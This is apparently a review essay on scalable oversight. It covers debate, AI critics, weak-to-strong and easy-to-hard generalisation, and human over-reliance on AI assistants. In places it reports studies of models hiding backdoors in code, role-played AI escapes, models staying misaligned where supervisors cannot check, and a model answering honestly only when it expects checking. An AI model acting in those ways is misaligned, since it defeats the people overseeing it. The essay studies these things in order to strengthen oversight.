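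For a developer, the useful comparison is between people assisted by a model and both the people alone and the model alone. If students are right 60 per cent of the time alone, the model 75 per cent alone, and the students with the model 70 per cent, the model has helped the students, but the developer would get more accurate judgements by using the model alone.

Leike points out that sandwiching stops working once no expert is better than the model. He suggests planting flaws instead. A researcher who changes one claim in the dam report knows that the altered version is probably worse, even without knowing how good the original was. But it is hard to plant mistakes that resemble the ones models make. Leike also suggests testing an assistant against a model trained to insert flaws that are as serious and as hard to notice as possible.

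### Early results

In 2021, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used task decomposition to summarise books. A model summarised short passages and then summarised its own summaries until one remained. Evaluators could compare each summary with the ones it was based on, which took much less time than reading the book. However, if an early summary leaves out a murder, someone who reads only the summaries has no way to notice.

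*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the main results on critiques and debate from the next three years. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise, so using a larger critic may only offset the added difficulty of checking a larger model.

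In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Leike, who worked on the project, explains that people added bugs to ChatGPT's answers and recorded what they had changed. The team then used RLHF to train the critic to be helpful and point out flaws. The trained critic missed far fewer bugs. Leike estimates that achieving the same improvement without this training would have taken about 30 times as much computing in the model's original training. However, the test favoured the critic because people had planted the test bugs in the same way as the training bugs.

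In a harder test, people had to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them. People with the critic's help were right more often on average, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out chance, and Leike calls the result "a resounding 'maybe.'" The critics also reported faults that did not exist, and more thorough critics tended to report more of them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that the critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

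Leike also describes an OpenAI project that made the answers easier to judge instead of helping the judge. The researchers trained one model to solve primary-school mathematics problems correctly and convince a small model that its solutions were right. They trained another to convince the small model of wrong solutions, and trained the small model to tell the two apart. Over several rounds of training, people also got quicker and more accurate at judging the solutions, although they had only 45 seconds for each. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. But the model that wrote checkable solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have, perhaps because it had to do all its thinking in the text that the small model checked.

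Debate helped judges who lacked information. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested judges on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. This advantage shrank when judges could read the story too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weaker model judges full access to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and found little or no benefit from debate. Much of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge had not seen. The dam report falls between these cases, because the judge has the maintenance log but no time to find the relevant line.

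### A critic that judges better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, in which a model must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests and answers supplied the gold labels.

For each problem, a strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether it agreed. Both then made two speeches, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for a position it hadn't chosen. Some earlier experiments had forced the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it needed to.

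The researchers measured judges with a score called macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", they calculated

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is how often the verdict is correct when the judge gives it, and R is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two results. It penalises judges who approve everything. If 70 per cent of solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41 per cent, because its F1 for "wrong" is zero.

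| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
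| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

On the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Approving fewer wrong solutions helps training more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because a model can learn to repeat a mistake that the judge accepts.

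Debate helped only when the critic judged solutions better than the judge did alone. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic had no real advantage, as it was slightly worse than the gpt-oss judge and only 0.7 points better than the small Qwen judge. In all five pairs, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, judges did so in 78 to 100 per cent of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic but only 16 to 31 per cent with one, because it had started to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were a witness statement. The small Qwen judge changed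 in the same way, but less.

Since both conditions failed on the same two pairs, the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The Gemini and Claude pairs worked on different problems from the other three, so their larger gains may be partly due to the task.

The second round of speeches made no measurable difference. For the three pairs that improved, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant that defended its own solution did not close the gap to debate. The useful part was a single independent critique, which takes fewer resources than a debate. These results are about judging finished answers, so the extra speeches could still help train the debaters.

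Once judges on the successful pairs had seen the critic's opening statement, their scores were within three points of the critic's. The debate seems mainly to have passed the critic's verdict on to the judge. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore use its verdict directly and get almost the same labels. A weaker judge is more useful when the developer doesn't trust the critic, but none of these critics was trying to deceive anyone. All the judges were models, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would check a critic's claims or defer to them.

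### What happens as the gap grows

An assistant that helps people judge a model's work today may fail once that model is much more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They measured each model's general ability by its Chatbot Arena Elo score, which is based on users' votes. A 400-point lead means that users should prefer the higher-scoring model's answers about 91 per cent of the time.

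They also gave each model separate Elo scores for playing the overseer (G) and the opponent (H) in each game. The overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Their theory is that skill at a game stays flat until a model reaches some minimum general ability, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. They used the fitted lines to calculate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability.

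| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate looks best, but the judge chooses between two sides, so guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time in a single debate. More encouragingly, on most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. The more capable opponents were better at writing backdoors that worked, but no better at hiding working ones.

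Oversight can proceed in several steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's role is easier, which gives it a 400-point advantage, and general ability improves both roles equally. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 50 per cent of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and both succeed 58 per cent of the time. With four 100-point steps, each succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only 52 per cent of the time. Without the overseer's advantage, the single step has a 9 per cent chance of success and the two steps together have a 6 per cent chance. Intermediate steps therefore don't help when overseers are at too great a disadvantage on the task.

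These games are rough stand-ins for real oversight. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect which answers people like. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the differences between the games. Those differences suggest that developers should look for tasks where judging is easier than deceiving and where extra skill helps the judge more than the deceiver.

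### When people trust the assistant too much

Human judges may stop looking for mistakes once an assistant has given its opinion, a problem that doesn't appear in these games. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ways to avoid this by having people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.1 per cent for individual people and 80.6 per cent for a majority vote.

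The fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while people's majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using people's verdicts on these sentences and the fact-checker's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations helped most, raising individual accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. People who saw this evidence were right 79.3 per cent of the time when the fact-checker was right, up from 71.3 per cent without help. When the fact-checker was wrong, the evidence did not measurably reduce accuracy, which was 64.0 per cent with it and 61.5 per cent without.

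People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, reaching about 85 per cent accuracy. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, so the benefit largely cancelled out. Another group read two AI arguments, one for each verdict. This prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit, perhaps because people ignored both arguments. It was a weak test of debate, since neither side could respond to the other.

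The combined accuracy of people and model rose from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent when people who had seen the evidence judged the difficult sentences. Part of this increase may have come from practice, because the 89.3 per cent figure was from an earlier round of the study. By a later round, the accuracy of unassisted people on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. In that round, seeing the evidence gave no measurable benefit, and showing people the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than people who had no help.

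Fact-checking suits this kind of assistance because a quotation can show whether a claim is true. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a wider range of questions. They showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the 122 questions where the model was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the model's own 37.7 per cent. The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong.

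Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This raised scores by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a web search, but lowered them by 42 on GPQA Diamond's science questions. All of these figures are very uncertain because they rest on an average of about 15 questions per dataset. Splitting brought no improvement on any of the three deception datasets, where people had to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving deceptively. This was because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, rather than whether the AI was lying.

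The most recent of these studies, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a more serious problem. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, with a reason for each, or worked through smaller questions prepared by Gemini. The table shows the accuracy of the most common answer among three people.

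| Assistance | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

Sonnet's suggestions barely changed people's overall accuracy, but they made people's mistakes more like the model's. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 of the 3,957 questions. People would have corrected about 500 of these mistakes without help, but only about 280 with its suggestions. Training Sonnet on the assisted judgements would therefore reward more of the errors it already makes, even though the evaluators looked almost as accurate as before.

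Offering alternatives didn't solve this. Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but included the right one among its suggestions. When this happened on one set of deception questions, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so they must have found the wrong answer or its explanation more convincing. Gemini's smaller questions also left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96 per cent of the answers.

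Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. They also compared people with the model's separate answers to the same questions, not with the exact advice each person saw. Still, the pattern is consistent with Jain and colleagues' result for reasoning and verdicts. The studies aren't fully independent, because Rishub Jain worked on all three and several other researchers worked on both of the later ones.

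People and the model still made different mistakes often enough that choosing between their answers could have improved accuracy. Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unassisted people would have been right 78.0 per cent of the time, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between them, mostly based on confidence, and on average these did slightly worse than using the better of the two. Confidence can't identify a mistake that the model makes with high confidence. In Xu and colleagues' deception tests, using confidence to separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones worked no better than chance.

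Shi and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, having people record their own verdict before they see any advice. This would preserve a correction that people might otherwise drop after seeing the advice. The developer would still have to decide which verdict to use when the person and the model disagree.

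## Can a model trained where feedback is good behave well where it is poor?

AI assistance is meant to improve feedback on hard tasks. A developer could also try to do without good feedback by relying on what the model already knows. A model trained on a lot of physics text may be able to answer questions that its evaluators can't. If so, further training only has to get it to use that knowledge.

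Suppose a developer wants a model that answers university physics questions correctly, but can only hire schoolteachers as evaluators. The teachers could mark answers to school questions, and would nearly always mark them correctly. If this training also makes the model more accurate on university questions, researchers call it easy-to-hard generalisation. The teachers could instead mark answers to the university questions, and would mark many of them incorrectly. If the model ends up more accurate than the teachers, researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation.

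Neither plan needs anyone to know the answers to the university questions. When the teachers mark only school questions, the university questions play no part in training. When they mark university questions badly, their marks only have to be good enough to show the model what kind of answer the teachers want. But a model trained on school questions might learn methods that don't work on harder ones, and a model trained on bad marks might learn to repeat the teachers' mistakes.

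### Training on easy questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested easy-to-hard generalisation on four sets of questions, covering school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and mathematical word problems.

A question can be hard in several ways, so the researchers used seven measures of difficulty. Six were based on people's ideas of difficulty: school grade, expert rating, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how well other models predicted the answer after training on different amounts of data. Models did worse on harder questions by every measure, but the measures agreed only weakly about which questions were hard.

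To see how much easy training helped, the researchers compared three scores on the same hard questions:

gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Here "untrained" is the model's score with no examples, "easy" is its score after training on easy questions, and "hard" is its score after training on hard ones. If the three scores are 50, 58 and 60 per cent, training on easy questions recovers 8 of the 10 points that training on hard ones adds, or 80 per cent.

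In most tests, easy training recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap. The main experiments used Llama-2-70B and put only eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. A model can't learn college physics from ten school questions, so the examples must mostly have drawn out knowledge it already had. Hase and colleagues also tested trivially simple examples in the right format. These gave different results from real questions, so the real questions did more than show the model how to lay out an answer.

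The percentage recovered does not measure the size of the gap. If training on hard questions would have added only two points, recovering the whole gap means a gain of just two points.

Hase and colleagues also argue that training on easy questions can be better value. They assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, so 40 easy labels cost the same as 20 hard ones. On the same budget, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions more often than not. In another test, they assumed that people mislabel hard questions twice as often. On the high-school and college questions, easy data worked better once 10 per cent of its labels, and so 20 per cent of the hard labels, were wrong. Both ratios are assumptions, but the real gap in labelling errors may be larger in specialist fields, where even experts get many answers wrong.

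The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. Training on eighth-grade science recovered 74 per cent of the gap on college questions, compared with 57 per cent for third-grade science. Some test questions may also have appeared in the text the models first learned from, in which case the models could have remembered the answers.

### Training a judge on easy problems

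A model trained on easy problems might be able to judge solutions to hard problems that it can't reliably solve. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MATH, the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues had used for step labels. The paper treated levels 1 to 3 of MATH's five difficulty levels as easy and 4 and 5 as hard, and used human labels or known answers only for the easy problems.

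The researchers trained a reward model to judge the steps of solutions to easy problems, then had it score solutions to problems of every level. In one test, a 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,024 solutions to each problem. The researchers added up the reward model's scores for all the solutions with the same answer and picked the answer with the highest total. This got 52.5 per cent of 500 test problems right. A majority vote over 256 solutions, without the reward model, got about 46 per cent, even when the model writing the solutions had trained on hard problems too. The advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard problems.

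A reward model trained on easy problems may generalize to hard ones better than a problem-solver does, because it only has to check one step at a time. A hard problem can consist of many steps that each resemble steps in easy problems. This advantage is smaller if the solution requires an idea that never appears in easy problems.

Using the reward model for reinforcement learning gave much weaker results on hard problems. In one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 28.2 to 45.4 per cent on easy problems but only from 12.2 to 14.9 per cent on hard ones, or about seven more correct answers out of roughly 260. Training on easy problems with rewards for correct final answers, and no reward model, had reached 14.1 per cent on the hard ones, so the reward model's judgements may account for only about two of those seven.

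A reward model trained on easy programming exercises also helped to pick correct programs for harder ones. The larger model solved 10.7 per cent of interview-level problems when the reward model chose from 16 programs, up from 6 per cent with a single attempt. On the hardest problems, from programming competitions, it solved three out of 100 instead of one.

### Wider gaps and newer tests

These experiments used models from 2023, and later researchers have examined the effect of the difficulty gap more closely. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels, using a statistical method that estimates how hard a question is based on which models answer it correctly. The benefit of training fell significantly as the difficulty gap between the training and test questions grew. This happened across model families and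 sizes, and also when models trained on hard questions and were tested on easy ones.

That conclusion conflicts less with the earlier work than it seems to, because Hase and colleagues also found a decline over large gaps in difficulty. The two studies also define difficulty differently. A question that people find hard because it is long may be no harder for a model, and training on short questions should then carry over easily to long ones. For human oversight, though, the relevant difficulty is the kind that makes people mislabel answers.

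The difficulty of chess puzzles for humans is well measured, because a chess website rates each puzzle by how often players of known strength solve it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained models at OpenAI on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles well above the level they had trained on. But on puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse. Since the training solutions were all correct, the difficulty gap alone was enough to stop the training from helping on these puzzles.

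*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) compared training on primary-school mathematics with training on problems rated above 8 on a nine-point difficulty scale. Both produced substantial improvements, and the final average scores differed by less than two points. Models trained on a mixture of difficulties generally did better than models trained on either alone, which suggests that a developer limited to easy questions loses variety as well as difficulty. The experiment is limited as a test of human oversight because a teacher model gave feedback on the student models' answers to both kinds of problem, and a person might not have been able to do so for the hard ones.

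### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

A developer may also hope that training on mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers, will improve a model's work on tasks that no program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by separately varying the training prompts and the source of the reward. The prompts ranged from mathematics problems to open-ended chat, and the reward came from either a checker or a reward model.

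The benefits mostly carried over from tasks with poor feedback to tasks with good feedback. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker. When the reward came from a checker, open-ended answers improved only up to a point, whatever the prompts. Further gains needed a reward model and were larger when the prompts were more open-ended.

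If this holds for larger systems, checkable tasks can't replace judgements of open-ended work, and people find those judgements hard to give. The study covers small models giving single answers without extended reasoning, so training on long checkable projects might carry over better. Model judges also scored the open-ended answers, and they may give high scores to the same features as the reward model does, which would exaggerate its advantage.

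Most open-ended chat is also fairly easy to judge. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about writing, which people can judge reliably. They think training on feedback about writing explains models' skill at it better than training on checkable tasks, which some people credit. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that training on checkable tasks will produce good research conclusions.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) uses "hard to verify" in an even milder sense, for mathematics problems whose answers come in too many forms for a simple checker. Those problems still have known answers, so improving on them would not show that a model can do well on work nobody can mark.

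### When the student does better than its supervisor

Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation using a small model in place of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on gold labels, then had it label new questions, many of them incorrectly. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on gold labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance.

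They then measured how far the student got from the supervisor's accuracy towards the ceiling:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment, an old image-recognition model, AlexNet, labelled pictures with 56.6 per cent accuracy. A stronger model trained on its labels reached 64.2 per cent, and the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9 per cent. The student therefore recovered

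(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 41.5 per cent

of the gap. If the student had only matched AlexNet, the result would have been zero.

A student can have lower accuracy than another and still recover more of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling. A smaller student supervised by AlexNet reached only 60.7 per cent accuracy, but its ceiling was 63.7 per cent, so it recovered 57.8 per cent of the gap.

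The formula can also attribute to the labels accuracy that the strong model could reach without them. Suppose a supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the strong model is right 75 per cent of the time before training, and its ceiling is 80 per cent. If training on the weak labels leaves the strong model at 75 per cent, the formula gives a recovery of 75 per cent of the gap, although the model has learned nothing. Hase and colleagues used the untrained model as their starting point for this reason. This matters in practice because Burns and colleagues found that a few examples in a prompt were often enough to bring their largest models close to the ceiling.

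The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest. The table shows how much of the gap students recovered when trained on the weak labels alone, and which extra step helped most.

| Task | Gap recovered from weak labels | Extra step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics and common sense | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the result from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
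| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the weakest supervisors, and above 40% for some pairs of similar size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large students |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

In RLHF, the reward model predicts people's preferences, so the weakest result is on the task closest to how developers train chatbots. If a supervisor predicted 60 per cent of preferences correctly and the ceiling were 75 per cent, a student that recovered 10 per cent of the gap would reach only 61.5 per cent. Even the ceiling measures agreement with people's preferences, which may be mistaken.

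Burns and colleagues don't know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language questions. One possibility is that a model represents whether a sentence is positive more clearly than which answer a particular group of evaluators would prefer. The extra training on conversations was meant to make the model represent the task more clearly, and its success fits this explanation. Burns and colleagues also didn't use the reward models for reinforcement learning, where a language model could have learned to exploit the reward models' remaining errors.

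No method worked everywhere. Intermediate models barely helped with the language questions and didn't help with reward modelling. Rewarding confidence made results slightly worse when the student was not much stronger than its supervisor. A student rewarded for confidence can reject its supervisor's wrong labels, but it can also reject correct ones when it is confidently wrong.

### Why a student may or may not copy mistakes

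A student that perfectly learned its supervisor's labels would be as accurate as the supervisor. To do better, it has to learn what most of the labels have in common without learning the mistakes.

A model can fairly easily do better than its feedback when the errors are random. Suppose a supervisor labels 80 per cent of true-or-false questions correctly and makes its mistakes at random. Most labels are then right on every kind of question, so a student model that learns the usual label for each kind can get every question right. If the supervisor instead gets every question about probability wrong, and those make up a fifth of the total, the student that fits the labels best will also get them wrong and stay at 80 per cent.

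Burns and colleagues created both situations with science questions. When the errors in the supervisor's labels were random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels. When the supervisor used only part of the information available to the student, its labels were just as accurate overall, but the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and hardly improved on the labels.

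They also made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to each question giving the supervisor's answer. Students then recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap on average, compared with about 20 per cent normally. Rewarding confidence raised this only to 4.6 per cent, although the same method had recovered about 80 per cent on the original questions.

The mistakes in the main experiments were between these extremes. A small model's errors are systematic, because they depend on what it has failed to understand, but they may be hard for a large model to predict. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones. In Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys, by contrast, the model itself had produced the wrong answers, so it could easily learn to repeat them.

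Human mistakes may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's mistakes. Language models learn from human writing, which contains common misconceptions and the arguments people make for them. A very capable model could therefore learn to predict what an evaluator would say, including when the evaluator is wrong. Burns and colleagues consider this one of the main differences between their experiments and the problem they want to solve, and think it may make their results too optimistic.

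Training for too long can also undo the benefit. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes, even before it had seen all the training data once. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap. But finding the peak required gold labels, which a developer with a hard-to-supervise task wouldn't have.

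*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. It proves limits on the student's errors that depend on how accurate the supervisor is on new questions and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A supervisor that is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions, for instance, should be right on about 70 per cent of them. A stronger student therefore still needs a reasonably good supervisor. The theory also implies that the student should not be trained too long on weak labels.

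### Critiques from a weaker model

A supervisor that can't tell whether an answer is right may still suggest how to improve it. A schoolteacher might not know the answer to a university physics problem but could ask whether the student had considered friction. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small model's comments could help a larger one in this way.

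They first left both models unchanged. The larger model answered a question, the smaller one criticised the answer, and the larger one revised it. This raised accuracy from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. On 60 competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, a gain of two problems.

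Some of this improvement may have come from having a second try, because the comparison was with the larger model's first answers, not with answers it had revised without a critique. When the researchers deliberately reused critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the larger model still did much better on IFEval than without any critique. At least one of 16 attempts was right on 88.0 per cent of questions, compared with 77.8 per cent. But on GPQA Diamond the bad critiques removed the benefit, so the content of the critiques mattered there.

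Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as if it had already received a useful critique. It wrote eight answers to each question, the small model criticised them, and the larger model revised them. The researchers kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They trained the larger model to choose much the same words without seeing the critique as it would have chosen after seeing it. They repeated this with new answers and critiques as the model changed.

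IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6 per cent to a peak of 68.7 and was still at that level when training ended. Accuracy on 121 science questions from GPQA rose from 38.2 per cent to a peak of 42.7, but fell back to 39.3 by the end. To stop training at the peak, a developer would have to test the model repeatedly on questions with known answers.

To use the filter, the researchers also had to know whether each revised answer was correct. The critic didn't need to know this, but the method still depended on accurate feedback about the task. A developer with an answer key could use it directly as the reward. Showing that weak critiques can help where nobody knows the answers would require training on them without that filter, or with one that relies on a fallible judge. Misleading critiques would then get into the training data, and they would be hardest to spot on the questions where the critic's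 help was most needed.

### Drawing out knowledge without labels

If the model already knows the answers, a developer might try to do without the supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), which Jin and colleagues mention, takes this approach, using the internal coherence of a model's answers to draw out what it knows.

Burns and colleagues suggest some properties a developer could look for without gold labels. The model should be willing to disagree with its supervisor, and getting its answers shouldn't require changing the model much. Its answers should also be consistent with one another. For example, a model that accepts that engineers inspected a valve in 2019 should reject the claim that they cancelled every inspection that year. If it accepts both claims, the developer can tell that at least one answer is wrong without reading the maintenance log.

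Consistency doesn't show which set of answers is true. If a test only checks that a model gives each statement and its denial opposite labels, true and false, the model would still pass with every label swapped. Testing the logical links between other statements can rule out the swap, but people can have a consistent set of false beliefs. A model that always answered as a physicist of 1880 would give fairly consistent but false answers about the aether.

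Some evidence suggests that training a model on poor labels can still make its knowledge easier to find. In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to fit a very simple classifier to a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72 per cent of the time on average. When they first trained the model on weak labels and then fitted the classifier with gold labels, accuracy rose to 78 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a model fully trained on gold labels. Because the classifier still needed gold labels, the result is a reason to look for label-free methods but does not prove that they work.

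### Checking whether the training carried over

The main objection to relying on generalisation is that a developer can't confirm it has worked without judging the model's work on the hard task. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety research. Suppose a developer wants a model that can design an experiment to reveal whether another AI is honest. Few people could reliably judge such a design, so the developer trains the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since a program can score those predictions. The two tasks look related, and predicting the results may require a good understanding of how AI models behave. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty properly, the model may have learned only what they measure, and someone would have to evaluate the experiments it designs to find out.

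All the experiments in this section avoided the problem by using hard questions with known answers. A developer could measure how performance changes over a range of such questions and extend the trend to harder ones. But a gradual decline across the questions people can mark wouldn't rule out a sudden drop beyond them. The chess models, for example, improved on puzzles well above their training level before the benefit disappeared.

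A better theory of generalisation could let developers predict when good behaviour will carry over from tasks with good feedback to tasks with poor feedback, but existing theory is far from this. For example, the 2025 limits on weak-to-strong errors depend on the supervisor's accuracy, which a developer would need gold labels to measure.

A more practical reply is to use expensive evaluation methods, possibly including debate, to check the model instead of training it. Bowkis and colleagues note that this could be more efficient than training on such judgements. A developer who can afford 200 careful judgements has far too few for most reinforcement learning but, if the judgements are accurate, enough to estimate the model's accuracy to within about 7 percentage points.

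Bowkis and colleagues also propose better stand-ins for work that nobody can judge. Researchers could use sandwiching tasks, which only experts can judge, or research problems solved after a model's training data ends. Using recently solved problems would reduce the risk that the model had read the answer. But people were able to solve these research problems, so success on them may not carry over to questions that stay open.

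Burns and colleagues also caution that their models had probably read human discussions of many of the tasks, which could make the right answers easy to draw out. Knowledge that a future model works out for itself may be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment offers some reassurance, because its students had learned from unlabelled pictures and still did better than their supervisor, but it tested image recognition, which people do well.

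### Skill and honesty

Even if a model's skill carries over to questions that evaluators judge poorly, its honesty might not. Suppose evaluators mark 1,000 easy questions without mistakes. A model could earn full marks by giving either the answer it has most reason to believe or the answer the evaluators would believe. Both policies produce the same 1,000 answers, so training on this feedback won't distinguish between them. The policies give different answers only on a harder question where the evaluators are wrong. The honest model then gives the right answer and may lose marks, while the other gives a wrong answer and wins approval.

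Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy questions may encourage a model to rely on its general sense of what is true, which would apply equally to hard questions. Their results are compatible with this, but people already knew the answers to all the hard questions in their tests, so a model that said whatever a well-informed person would say could have done just as well.

Other research suggests that a model's good behaviour may not extend beyond what its supervisor knows. Jin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which strong models behaved acceptably on prompts their weak supervisor understood but remained misaligned on prompts it didn't. A developer who tested such a model only on prompts the supervisor understood would have missed the problem.

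Burns and colleagues' plan for using weak-to-strong generalisation also assumes that the model has no long-term goals of its own before this training begins. A model with such goals might answer honestly when it expected that someone could check, and otherwise give whatever answer served those goals. Its high marks on easy questions would then be evidence of its ability, but not of how it would use that ability on questions nobody could mark.

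## What follows for training systems whose work people cannot check?

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, combines most of the difficulties described so far. AI companies want AI agents to take over more of this research. Its most important product is a judgement about whether the next model is safe to use, which few people could check.

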